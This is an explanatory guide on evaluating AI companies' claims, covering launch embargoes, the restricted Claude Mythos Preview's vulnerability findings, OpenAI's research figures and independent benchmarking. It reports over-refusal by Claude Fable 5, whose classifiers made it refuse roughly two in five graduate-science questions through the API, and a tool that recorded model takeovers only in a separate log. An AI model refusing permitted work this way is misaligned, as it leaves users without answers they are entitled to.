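About two weeks before it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, OpenAI invited five developers to its headquarters: Claire Vo, Theo Browne, Ben Hylak, Shawn Wang and Willison. Willison had to sign an NDA and a waiver for the use of video. On launch day, Willison (2025) wrote that OpenAI had paid the five for a couple of hours of their time, during which a professional crew filmed them trying the model. He later added that OpenAI had not asked for any control over what he wrote, except that he keep to the embargo.

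Their first verdicts were mostly favourable. In Latent Space's *GPT-5 Hands-On*, Hylak called the model "the closest to AGI we've ever been" and the best coding model in the world. The review also found it worse at writing than GPT-4.5 and predicted that most people who weren't developers would not appreciate it for months. Browne loved the model. After two weeks of use, Willison (2025) wrote in *GPT-5* that it was his new favourite model but "not a dramatic departure" from earlier ones.

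Many users were unhappy with GPT-5. Fortune (2025) described a weekend of complaints about worse performance and the loss of older models. Much of the blame fell on the router, which decided how powerful a model should answer each question. The day after launch, Sam Altman admitted that the router had broken for part of the first day, so GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" (quoted in Willison, *GPT-5 rollout updates*). OpenAI soon changed how the router made its decisions, promised to show users which model was answering, and brought back the older GPT-4o for paying customers.

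After some viewers called him a shill, Browne then published a second video explaining that the public GPT-5 was not the same as the one he had tested. Birchtree's *Don't learn the wrong lesson* accepted that he was sincere but suspected that taking part in the launch had raised his opinion of the model, which Browne denied. The blogger admitted feeling the same excitement while recording a podcast at a company's conference. The suspicion is plausible, but no one can tell from one reviewer's enthusiasm how much of it came from the event.

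OpenAI could also have got favourable verdicts without influencing anyone, because choosing the testers can have the same effect as choosing the tasks. It had invited five people who build software, and GPT-5 was especially good at that. Much of the backlash came from people who used ChatGPT for conversation and missed GPT-4o.

Early access could still reveal the problem with GPT-5's router, which chose the model that handled each request. Ethan Mollick had used GPT-5 before launch and repeatedly asked it to draw an otter using a laptop on a plane. About two-thirds of the time, the router treated this as an easy request and the picture was poor. Otherwise it chose a stronger model and the picture was much better. Mollick wrote in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, that the router was "somewhat arbitrary" and that adding "think hard" to a request helped. His review opened by calling GPT-5 "a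 big deal", and a reader who saw only that would have missed the most useful part.

### A retreat, and the embargoes of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI took a group of influencers to cabins in New York's Hudson Valley to test and promote a new tool for office work. Straight Arrow News' *OpenAI influencer retreat sparks debate over AI, sponsorships and ‘selling out’* reports that the guests included people who give advice on careers and technology. One guest called it the company's first brand trip. OpenAI would not say how many people it had invited or how many had declined.

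The guests' posts were mostly upbeat, and many of the replies were hostile. At least one guest deleted a post. Another, Grace McCarrick, defended the trip and said she "didn't for one second consider it could be controversial". Most of the critics quoted in the article objected to data centres and to AI companies in general, so their anger is weak evidence about whether the posts described the tool accurately. The more basic problem is that the guests had come to promote the tool, so their followers could learn what it was for but not how it compared with its rivals.

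An OpenAI spokesperson said the company valued such creators "just as we do traditional media and other marketing partners". As the phrase suggests, a company offers access for marketing, though reporters may not think of themselves as marketing partners.

Press embargoes on model launches are harder to document, because reporters seldom publish the terms they accepted. In September 2026, OpenAI sent reporters a draft of its launch post for GPT-6 Astra, and the ARC-AGI-3 score changed before publication. A reporter who relied on the draft without checking the final post would have published an outdated score. Anyone who works from embargoed material should compare it with the final version before publishing, and ask about any changes.

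Independent testers are often more open about their access. In April 2026, Willison told readers that he had previewed GPT-5.5. In June, his *Initial impressions of Claude Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) began by saying that he'd had no early access to that model. Because he discloses both, readers can compare his verdicts on models he saw early with those on models he got when everyone else did.

### Terms to refuse, and terms to get in writing

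A reporter should refuse any agreement that bans outside comment, limits it to people the source has approved, or lets the company approve the article. Reporters should also refuse financial penalties for unwelcome coverage and any ban on telling readers that the agreement exists. An embargo that ends after sales begin is also bad for readers. Reason mentions a video game whose reviewers had to stay silent until 12 hours after customers could buy it.

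A reporter who refuses an embargo usually loses little, because they can call experts when it ends and publish a few hours late. Ivan Oransky, who runs the blog Embargo Watch, asked why reporters feel they must publish as soon as an embargo ends even when they don't think they have "the whole story". A few hours may be a real loss for a news agency that competes on minutes, but it can publish a short story that attributes every claim to the company and add outside views as they arrive.

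If the terms are acceptable, the reporter or tester should have the company confirm these points by email:

- the hour and time zone at which the embargo ends, and whether it ends early if anyone else publishes
- permission to show the material and the model's answers to experts who accept the same embargo, as the FDA allowed in its 2011 policy
- which version of the model the tester has, and a promise to report any changes before launch
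- permission to publish all test results, including failures
- what any NDA covers, and the date on which it ends
- whether the company may use the tester's name, words or image in its advertising

Analysts at investment firms should ask their lawyers before accepting an embargo or early access, because trading on unpublished information about a listed company, such as Google's parent, can be illegal.

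### What to test before the embargo ends

Two hours with a model is enough to answer a narrow question but not to reach a general verdict. A tester should bring tasks from real work, including some that the current best model fails, and run each one on both that model and the new one. Without the comparison, the tester can easily credit the new model with something the old one could already do. The tester should also use the product that readers will get. Someone who tried GPT-5 only through a programming tool could easily have missed the router's faults in ChatGPT.

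Repeating one task is often more useful than adding another. Mollick's otter request produced a poor picture about two times in three. Someone who tried it three times would have a one-in-three chance of getting all poor or all good pictures, and so missing the inconsistency. With five tries, that chance falls to about 14%.

A short test can miss rare faults. If a fault appears in 5% of uses, a tester who runs 20 tasks has a 36% chance of never seeing it. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users when GPT-5 came out, so some of them would have met the same fault almost immediately. This is one reason many complaints can follow good early reviews, even if all the reviewers were honest and competent.

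The tester should save every prompt and answer, with the date and model version. If the company changes the model before launch, those records are the only way to find out what difference the change made.

### What to tell readers, and when to judge again

Readers need to know what the company gave, what it asked for in return and what it did not control. Mollick covered most of this in three short sentences, saying that he takes no money from AI companies, has no agreements with them except NDAs, and does not show them his posts in advance. Willison also attaches notes to individual posts. One note, listed in *6 posts tagged “disclosures”* (2025), says that Microsoft paid for his flight, hotel and some dinners when he previewed a coding tool, but not for his time. Readers also need to know about personal ties. Platformer's *GPT-5 is alive* begins by disclosing that the writer's boyfriend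 works at Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor.

For an embargoed review, a note like this would be enough: "OpenAI gave us the model four days ago on condition that we publish nothing before 10 a.m. today. It paid us nothing and did not see this article. The company says it has changed the model since our tests." The note lets readers decide how much weight to give the review, though it doesn't remove any bias. Few readers will see it if it is on a separate page.

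Platformer's launch-day column also warned readers that a model's release day is the worst time to review it. The columnist had attended OpenAI's press briefing and had some good experiences with GPT-5, but mainly wanted more time with it. He had needed months with three companies' models to decide that o3 was the best for most of his purposes. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* covered the complaints and OpenAI's response a few days later, and the first column needed no retraction because it had not claimed to be a final verdict.

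A second verdict is usually worth publishing about a week after launch, when the tester has had time to run the saved tasks again on the public version. If the company is still making large changes, the tester should say so and wait until those changes are finished. The tester should state in the new article which judgements have changed, and link to it from the launch-day review, since many readers will find that review through a search months later.

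Both early enthusiasts and early critics should do this. Anyone who dismissed GPT-5 after using it on 7 August may have been judging a broken router. Within days of the launch, Zvi Mowshowitz listed its faults in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, but he expected people to be happy with the model once things settled down.

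## Judging claims about models outsiders cannot use

A reporter who turns down an embargo can usually try the model a few hours later. If a company announces a capability but withholds the model, the reporter may never get to try it. Outsiders must rely on what the company publishes and what the people it gives access to choose to report. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is a well-documented case, and seven months of later evidence show which of the company's claims and which of the objections were right.

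### What Anthropic claimed, and why it held the model back

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose AI model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing*, published on 7 April 2026, that the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting such flaws. It said the model had found thousands of serious flaws in a few weeks, nearly all without human guidance, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

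Anthropic feared that attackers would use such a model to exploit flaws faster than developers could repair them, and it did not yet have safeguards that blocked the most dangerous requests. It also expected other companies to build similar models soon, so it wanted defenders to have a head start. Project Glasswing gave model access to eleven launch partners, including Microsoft, Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software.

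Everyone else got a 244-page system card, the first Anthropic had published for a model it was not selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. They also got three examples of flaws developers had already repaired. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Willison (2026) traced the repair in OpenBSD's public code on the day of the announcement and found that the lines around it were about 27 years old (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). This confirmed the flaw and its age, but not that an AI had found it.

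Anthropic published hashes of its descriptions of many flaws that developers had not yet repaired. A hash is a string of characters computed from a document. Nobody can reconstruct the document from the hash, but anyone who later receives the document can recompute the hash and check whether it matches. A match proves that Anthropic had written the description by the time it published the hash, but not that the flaw is real or that the model found it alone. Anthropic now keeps a public ledger of these hashes (Anthropic, 2026). It warns that the ledger's dates come from its own records and can be earlier than the day a hash first appeared, so an outsider who wants to rely on the dates should save a copy of the ledger.

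### What outsiders could not check in April

The main early criticism came from the security researchers Bruce Schneier and David Lie in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026). They thought Anthropic was trying to act responsibly, but complained that the public had seen only "a highlight reel of spectacular successes". Nobody outside the company knew how often the model reported flaws that did not exist. If most of its reports were false alarms, skilled people would still have to do most of the work. Anthropic had said that its contractors agreed with the model's severity ratings 89% of the time, but that figure covered only 198 cases, and outsiders did not know how Anthropic had chosen them.

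Other figures were easy to misread. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had produced 181 working attacks on an old version of Firefox, while its previous model had produced two in several hundred attempts. The 181 were successful attempts, not separate flaws, and Mozilla had already fixed the flaws they used.

Schneier and Lie also doubted that Mythos was unique. The security company AISLE had reproduced many of the published examples with smaller public models. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* asked whether "most dangerous" had become a way of saying "most powerful", and whether the talk of danger hid a shortage of computing capacity. The US Treasury and the Federal Reserve reportedly warned major banks about the model within days, before these questions were settled.

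Willison agreed that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to create excitement, but thought the caution was justified this time. Maintainers of Linux and curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had recently described a sudden improvement in security reports written with AI. Their experience was with models already in use, so it did not depend on Anthropic's claims about Mythos.

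### What testers and partners reported

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the withheld model on its own tasks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI had also built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. No earlier model had completed it, but Claude Opus 4.6, which anyone could buy, averaged 16 steps.

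AISI cautioned that it could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system, because the simulated network had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

In May it tested a newer version, which finished the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The rise from three to six is weak evidence of improvement, because two equally good versions would differ by at least that much in about a quarter of such comparisons. The new version also solved a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

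Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had worked with Anthropic since February. In *The zero-days are numbered* (2026), Mozilla reported that it had used an early version of Mythos Preview to find 271 flaws, which it fixed in Firefox 150. Its earlier work with Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes. Schneier, who had asked for better evidence a few days before, called 271 "an extraordinary number" in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026).

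The two totals do not show that Mythos was twelve times as good as Opus, because Mozilla's team had gained two months of experience by then and may have searched more code or spent more on computing. The advance was in speed and quantity. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Mozilla as saying that an "elite human researcher" could have found every one of the bugs.

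The most thorough sceptical account, flyingpenguin's *Executive Summary for Claude Mythos Project Glasswing* (2026), objects that Mozilla's official advisories list only about three bugs, not 271. The difference is probably in the counting, because Mozilla often groups many internally found bugs under one identifier. Mozilla also had little reason to invent repairs to its own browser, whose code is public.

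Outsiders know much less about the other partners. Anthropic reported in May that about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, and that Cloudflare, which protects websites, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Most partners had not published the details, since attackers could use them. The blog flyingpenguin points out that Google, Nvidia and Cisco are investors in Anthropic, which gives them a reason to praise its model. But the blog also reports that Cisco tested six leading models and found that its results did not depend on Mythos, which an investor set on promoting the model would be unlikely to publish.

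### How 23,019 suspected flaws became 1,094

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (22 May 2026) gave the first detailed figures. They cover more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read.

| Stage | Number | Who judged |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws of any severity | 23,019 | The model |
| Suspected flaws rated high or critical | 6,202 | The model |
| Of those 6,202, assessed so far | 1,752 | Six outside firms, and in a few cases Anthropic |
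| Of those 1,752, real | 1,587 (90.6%) | The same |
| Of those 1,752, real and serious | 1,094 (62.4%) | The same |

Anthropic then estimated that the model had found "nearly 3,900" serious flaws. It multiplied 6,202 by 62.4%, which gives about 3,870. That total includes the 1,094 confirmed flaws and about 2,780 more, which is 62.4% of the 4,450 that nobody had assessed. More than 70% of the estimated total therefore came from flaws that no person had looked at.

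If the firms had assessed a random sample, chance would move the projection by only about 120 either way. But nobody outside Anthropic knows how it chose the 1,752 reports. The firms may have started with the most alarming or best-documented ones, in which case a smaller share of the rest would be confirmed. If the unassessed reports were half as likely to be serious as the assessed ones, the total would be about 2,500. The projection could also be too low, because it leaves out almost 17,000 suspected flaws that the model rated as less serious, and reviewers might upgrade some of them.

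The figure of 1,094 is firmer because a person assessed each case, normally by reproducing the flaw. It still depends on firms that Anthropic chose and engaged. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says that the findings these firms confirm as real include duplicates and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, so the 1,094 may count the same flaw more than once.

These figures also partly resolved Schneier and Lie's concerns. Fewer than one in ten of the assessed reports were false alarms, far fewer than they had feared. In April's figures, reviewers agreed with 89% of the severity ratings in the first 198 cases, but by May they considered only 62.4% of the supposedly serious flaws both real and serious. The two measures differ somewhat, but the early sample probably overstated the ratings' accuracy.

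SecurityWeek's *Anthropic* (2026) reported another pair of numbers, saying that outside firms had reviewed 1,900 findings and confirmed 1,726. Those numbers cover findings of every severity, while the 1,752 reviewed and 1,587 confirmed cover only findings that the model had rated as serious. The confirmation rates are almost identical, but a reporter who takes one number from each pair will get the wrong rate.

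Sceptics made a worse mistake with the repairs. flyingpenguin compared 75 repairs with 23,019 suspected flaws, a rate of 0.3%, but developers can't repair flaws that nobody has reported to them. Anthropic had told developers about only 530 of the serious flaws, and they had repaired 75 of those, or 14%. For flaws of every severity, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded 97 repairs out of 1,596 reports.

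Anthropic explained that many reports were recent, that some developers repair flaws without announcing it, and that volunteers were overloaded. Some volunteers had asked it to slow down. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), Schneier still found "something fishy about the data" and objected that the company was asking the public to trust it while withholding the details.

### The count in November

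By 2 November, Anthropic's dashboard listed 37,966 suspected flaws. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to maintainers, who had repaired 629. These totals include every severity and several Claude models, so subtracting the May figures for serious flaws from them would not measure progress.

A week later, VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, counted only 217 repairs in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) and called the record damning. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared both counts and found that the 217 were the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, while the 629 included every reported flaw for which maintainers had released a repair. VulnCheck had also found 442 public vulnerability records it could attribute to Anthropic. Maintainers usually publish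 such a record once a repair exists, so 629 looks closer to the truth than 217, although some of the 442 may come from outside the programme.

VulnCheck also noticed that the ledger's duplicates had jumped from 2 to 1,670 in two months, and took this as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first while Anthropic's reports waited. Anthropic's definitions suggest a different explanation, because a "duplicate" in the ledger means that two of the company's own findings were the same bug. Such duplicates do less to undermine the claim that the flaws were new, but they do show that Anthropic had been overcounting. The company lowered three of its published totals after finding them.

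Most of the reported flaws had no outside review before maintainers saw them. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Anthropic could not check its findings fast enough and had begun sending unverified ones in bulk to maintainers who asked for them. By November, these unverified findings made up 3,225 of the 5,087 reports.

The unverified reports gave outsiders their best look at what the models produce before anyone removes the mistakes. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, received 45 of them on 5 November. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, judged that five were low-severity vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs. He judged the last completely wrong, because following its advice would have created the flaw it described. Stenberg concluded that the reports were high quality but "way too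 eager to call them vulnerabilities".

Of Anthropic's 45 reports to curl, 91% described a real problem, close to the rate that Anthropic's firms had found, but only 11% described what curl considers a vulnerability. curl had recently raised its standard for vulnerabilities, which lowered the second figure. Anthropic had rated 44 of the reports as low severity and one as medium, so the batch can't show whether its ratings of serious flaws are accurate. Anthropic also did not say which model had produced the reports. VulnCheck had earlier reported that curl rejected 19 of 34. That count was provisional, and it made the reports sound worse than they were because most of the rejected ones still described bugs.

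curl's experience also shows how little an empty list proves. In August Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more in curl. According to Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, AISLE, where Fort works, then found six flaws within days. Stenberg backs up AISLE's general record, crediting it in *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026) with 35 published flaws, more than any other finder. But Anthropic later found one of high severity in curl, as Stenberg mentioned in a weekly email of 14 November.

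### Which claims and doubts held up

Anthropic's claim that its model had found thousands of serious flaws was probably true. With 1,094 confirmed by May, the total would reach 2,000 if only about one in five of the unassessed reports were serious, unless duplicates were very common. Outsiders still can't check the claim that the model had found flaws in every major operating system and browser. The ledger's public entries include Linux, FreeBSD and a Mozilla security library, but Microsoft and Apple can fix their own products without appearing in it.

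Similar models soon followed Mythos, as predicted, and critics were right that it was not unique. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* (2026) reports that AISI had estimated in February that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every 4.7 months. By May, both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had clearly exceeded that trend.

Cheap reproductions of the showcase findings are weaker evidence than they seem, because someone who looks for a published flaw already knows that it exists and roughly where it is. Niels Provos, who wrote the flawed BSD code in 1998, did more than reproduce a finding and used public models and open-source software to discover new flaws as well. The model mattered less, and the software around it more, than Anthropic's announcement implied. flyingpenguin showed that another group had repaired the showcased FreeBSD flaw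 in its own version of the code in 2007. That repair may have been in the model's training data, so the flaw was a poor example of discovery, even though FreeBSD's users still needed the repair.

Mozilla repaired hundreds of flaws, and AISI measured a clear advance with tests that Anthropic had not chosen, so people who dismissed the whole announcement as marketing were wrong. The doubts about severity ratings were right, and maintainers seem to be stricter than Anthropic's reviewers. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings.

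The hardest question to settle is whether the model was too dangerous to release. VulnCheck found that attackers had used only 2 of the 442 recorded flaws. That could mean the flaws were little use to attackers, or that developers repaired them in time, which was the purpose of the restriction. By June Anthropic was selling Claude Fable 5, a public next-generation model with added safeguards. The restriction had been temporary, as the company had said it hoped, but this doesn't show whether it was necessary in April.

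### OpenAI's figures on its own research

Maintainers can eventually check at least some of the company's claims about software flaws, but nobody outside OpenAI can check the figures it published on 18 November 2026 in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. OpenAI estimated that in October its AI agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that staff gave them and that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

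The increase from 23% to 46% could come from better agents, a different mix of tasks or more generous grading. If agents did only the two kinds of work above, at those success rates, an increase in monitoring from 10% to 39% of tasks would raise overall success from 30% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. Changes in the mix could also hide improvement, since researchers may hand over harder tasks as they come to trust the agents. OpenAI could largely settle how much the agents improved by running the March and October agents on the same tasks and letting an outsider grade a random sample of the results.

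A success rate is also a poor measure of how much an agent speeds up research. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, checking the agent's work takes half an hour, and the person has to redo every failure from scratch. At a 23% success rate, the agent saves an average of 11 minutes per task. At 46%, it saves 53 minutes, almost five times as much. But if checking takes an hour and a half, using the agent takes longer on average than doing the task by hand, even at 46%.

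OpenAI reported that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. This is good evidence of heavy use but weaker evidence of value, because researchers don't pay the bill and OpenAI's own costs may be well below its list prices.

OpenAI has an interest in favorable numbers, since it had already announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". But it also published the unflattering 25%, and some improvement fits what outside testers have seen in its public models. An outsider can reasonably conclude that the agents now do a substantial share of short research tasks, and that their success depends heavily on the kind of work. The figures don't show that AI does 46% of OpenAI's research, or that the research goes twice as fast as in March.

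### A proof that a computer checked

Two days later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers and was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Here outsiders could confirm the main claim at once, without using the model or trusting Anthropic.

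Alpöge had published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematics. A fairly small program called the kernel tests whether each step follows from the rules of logic and what came before, regardless of whether a person or an AI wrote it. Lean can also list every assumption that a proof relies on, which would expose a gap that the author had assumed away.

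People still have to check that the final statement is really the Riemann hypothesis, because a correct proof of a subtly different statement would also pass. This takes much less work than reading the proof, and many mathematicians can do it. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its mathematical library, certified the proof on 21 November after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside the company, also confirmed it, along with a 76,000-line version that had appeared on 25 November.

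The check establishes that the theorem is true, but not how much of the work Claude did alone, because the file contains the finished argument and no record of how anyone found it. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The account is first-hand, but Alpöge is an Anthropic employee. To test it, outsiders would need the full record of the conversations, including the failed attempts and the computing cost. Terence Tao made a similar point about the previous year's Olympiad results.

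The theorem also doesn't show how often Claude would succeed on other open problems, since companies rarely announce the ones their models fail to solve. But it is much stronger evidence than a polished demonstration, because there was no existing proof that Claude could have memorised. Claude and a mathematician together proved something that no one had managed to prove in more than 160 years.

### Evidence ranked by the trust it needs

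The table starts with the evidence that requires the least trust in the company. Evidence near the top often answers a narrower question than the one people care about, as the proof did.

| Kind of evidence | Example | What an outsider still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| A result that a computer can check | The Riemann proof | The checking program, and the people who confirmed what the formal statement means |
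| A public repair to public code | The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw | The company's word on how it found the flaw |
| A verdict from people who must deal with the result | curl's review of 45 reports | The maintainers' judgement and their definition of a vulnerability |
| An outside body's own test of the withheld model | AISI's simulated attacks | The tester, and that the company supplied the model it described |
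| A partner's report on its own product | Mozilla's 271 repairs | A partner that the company chose |
| A count by reviewers whom the company engaged | 1,094 serious flaws | The reviewers, and the company's choice of cases |
| The company's measurements on its own tasks | OpenAI's 46% | The company's tasks, grading and arithmetic |
| A projection, or the model's own ratings | "Nearly 3,900" serious flaws | All of the company's data, and an assumption that nobody has tested |

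How much evidence someone needs depends on what they plan to do with it. In June flyingpenguin advised readers to postpone any decision that rested on Anthropic's claims until the company published the report it had promised by July. That was sensible advice for a business deciding whether to pay five times as much for Mythos as for Anthropic's best public model, but bad advice for a hospital deciding how quickly to install security updates. Updating faster has little downside if the company is exaggerating, and by the end of April the hospital already had evidence from OpenBSD's repair, AISI's tests and Mozilla's 271 repairs.

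## Testing a released model independently

Once a model is on sale, outsiders can test it without asking permission. Independent verification is a check that anyone can repeat, or one done by people whom the company does not select or pay and whose work it does not edit. It can be cheap. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of about a hundred everyday tasks, such as reading information from a photo, that costs less than $50 to run on models from seven companies. The team, most of whom were interns at the Investigative Journalism Foundation, runs it every day.

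### How to run a test

The tasks should be new to the developer. A tester can write them or take them from recent work that was never online. Sending a task to a company's service shows it to the company, so a tester who plans to reuse the tasks needs the company to agree not to store them.

Before the first run, the tester should write down the test setup and the grading rule, including what happens if the model refuses or runs out of time. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) gives the full prompt and the software the model can use. It also limits the model to one million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and the model must submit an answer once it reaches 660,000. A tester who set such limits after seeing the results could choose limits that favoured a particular model.

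The tester should record the model's exact name, its effort setting and the date. The date matters because a company can change a model without renaming it. In a trial of GardenBench in July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to get worse within days, and OpenAI announced on 29 July that it had changed the model.

Repeating each task shows how consistent the model is. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues cite a study in which an agent succeeded 60% of the time on a single run, but 25% when it had to succeed in all eight runs. If every task had been equally hard, the second figure would have been under 2%, so the agent must have been reliable on some tasks and erratic on others.

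Repeating a test can't make up for having too few tasks. If a model solves 60% of 50 tasks, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. Running each task five times averages out the model's inconsistency, but not the chance involved in choosing those 50 tasks. A small lead is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro set a record of 13% on 48 very hard problems, but it had solved only one more than Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, and Epoch said the difference was not statistically significant.

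Testers should also report what a test cost, partly because the cost determines who can afford to repeat it. One comparison of nine models on nine benchmarks cost $40,000, or about $500 for each model on each benchmark. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost of benchmarking frontier models grows by a factor of 3 to 18 each year.

Finally, the tester should publish the prompts, code, settings and number of tasks, along with the model's full answers to a few sample tasks. The other tasks can stay private. Epoch has published 12 of its 338 FrontierMath problems, with logs of how models attempted them. ARC Prize publishes replays showing every move a model made in its public games, and in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* it released the software it used to study 160 of those replays. Outsiders can use such records to find faults in a test without seeing the private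 tasks.

### Who runs the public tests, and who pays

Four organisations produce many of the outside results that reporters quote.

| Tester | Who pays | Example of access before release | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | OpenAI paid for FrontierMath | GPT-5.4 | Hard mathematics, with one published setup |
| Artificial Analysis | A private firm; its article on Claude Fable 5 does not say who paid for the tests | Claude Fable 5 | Ten tests combined into one index, with the cost |
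| ARC Prize | Individuals, foundations and AI companies | Claude Opus 5 | Unfamiliar puzzles and games, with two labelled setups |
| METR | Donors | GPT-5 | The length of task that a model can complete |

ARC Prize has the most explicit rules. It names all its donors and gives them no access to its private tasks. Staff and board members with a personal interest in an AI company do not take part in decisions about testing that company's models. Three outside academics review the policy, but not individual results. The foundation publishes results within 30 days of a model's release and does not let sponsors delay them.

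The policy has weaknesses. ARC Prize uses a single run, so readers can't see how much a score would vary. The policy also limits each run to $10,000, but GPT-6 Astra's best standard run on ARC-AGI-3 cost $26,000. ARC Prize must have made an exception or counted the cost differently.

METR measures what it calls a time horizon. It times skilled people on a range of tasks and estimates how long a task can be before the model fails half the time. According to Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*, GPT-5's time horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes on software tasks. METR did this work before the release, under an NDA, and told readers about the legal review of its report. (METR also has staff working within Anthropic.)

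Early access lets testers publish on launch day, but the company decides how long they have to test the model. ARC Prize explained in *Claude Opus 5* (2026) that a short testing window had left time to run ARC-AGI-3 at only one effort level. An early-access result is also not fully independent, because the company chose the tester. Readers can have more confidence in the result once the tester or someone else has repeated it on the public model.

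### Which model was Claude Fable 5?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that Fable 5 was the same trained model as the restricted Claude Mythos 5, with extra safeguards. Separate programs called classifiers screened requests for topics such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. In Anthropic's own apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered any request the classifiers flagged. Through the API, the interface software developers and most testers use, Fable refused flagged requests unless the developer had turned on a fallback to Opus.

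Testers therefore had to decide whether to score Fable alone or the service a customer would get. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from The Batch, describes four different choices.

| Tester | What it did with flagged requests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Counted Opus's answers | 64.9 on its index, in first place |
| Vals AI | Published scores with Opus's answers and with refusals as failures | 93.18% or 55.56% on GPQA Diamond |
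| Agents' Last Exam | Reported Fable's own tasks separately | 22.8% on those tasks, 22.0% overall |
| ARC Prize | Did not test the model | None |

Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Opus took over on about 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly science questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, where Fable set a record of 53%, Opus took over on 9% of the questions. If Opus got those right about as often as it did on the whole test, its answers added roughly 4 points to Fable's score. Without them, Fable would have beaten Opus by about 3 points instead of 7.

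On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable came second on Vals AI's ranking when Opus answered the questions it refused, and 94th without that fallback. Its score without the fallback was 55.56%, and the 38-point difference consists entirely of questions that Fable refused and Opus answered correctly. If Opus was right about 93% of the time, Fable refused around 40% of the test and was right on about 93% of the questions it answered. The lower score therefore doesn't mean that Fable was bad at science, but a biologist who used it through the API without the fallback would have had about two in five questions refused.

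Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) ranked the model first on every coding benchmark for which it had a result. Counting refusals as failures lowered the model's score on Vals AI's overall index by only 0.22 points.

Agents' Last Exam, the benchmark of multistep professional work, ran Fable in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which could switch to Opus in the middle of a task. The tool recorded the switch only in a separate log, so a tester who didn't check it would have credited Fable with Opus's work. Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, compared with 23.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus had taken over.

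The testers reported that Fable refused about 35% of the tasks, but the overall rate of 22.0% implies that Opus took over on only about 15%. The testers may have counted refusals and takeovers differently. Either way, Fable was much better than Opus and about level with GPT-5.5.

ARC Prize refused to test Fable because Anthropic required every user to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days. Testing would have given Anthropic a copy of ARC Prize's private games. Some other testers also held back their private questions.

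Anthropic had said that the fallback occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Testers saw much higher rates on graduate-level science exams, but Anthropic's figure can still be true because most customers use the model for other work. In Artificial Analysis's test of ordinary professional work, Opus took over on only 2% of tasks.

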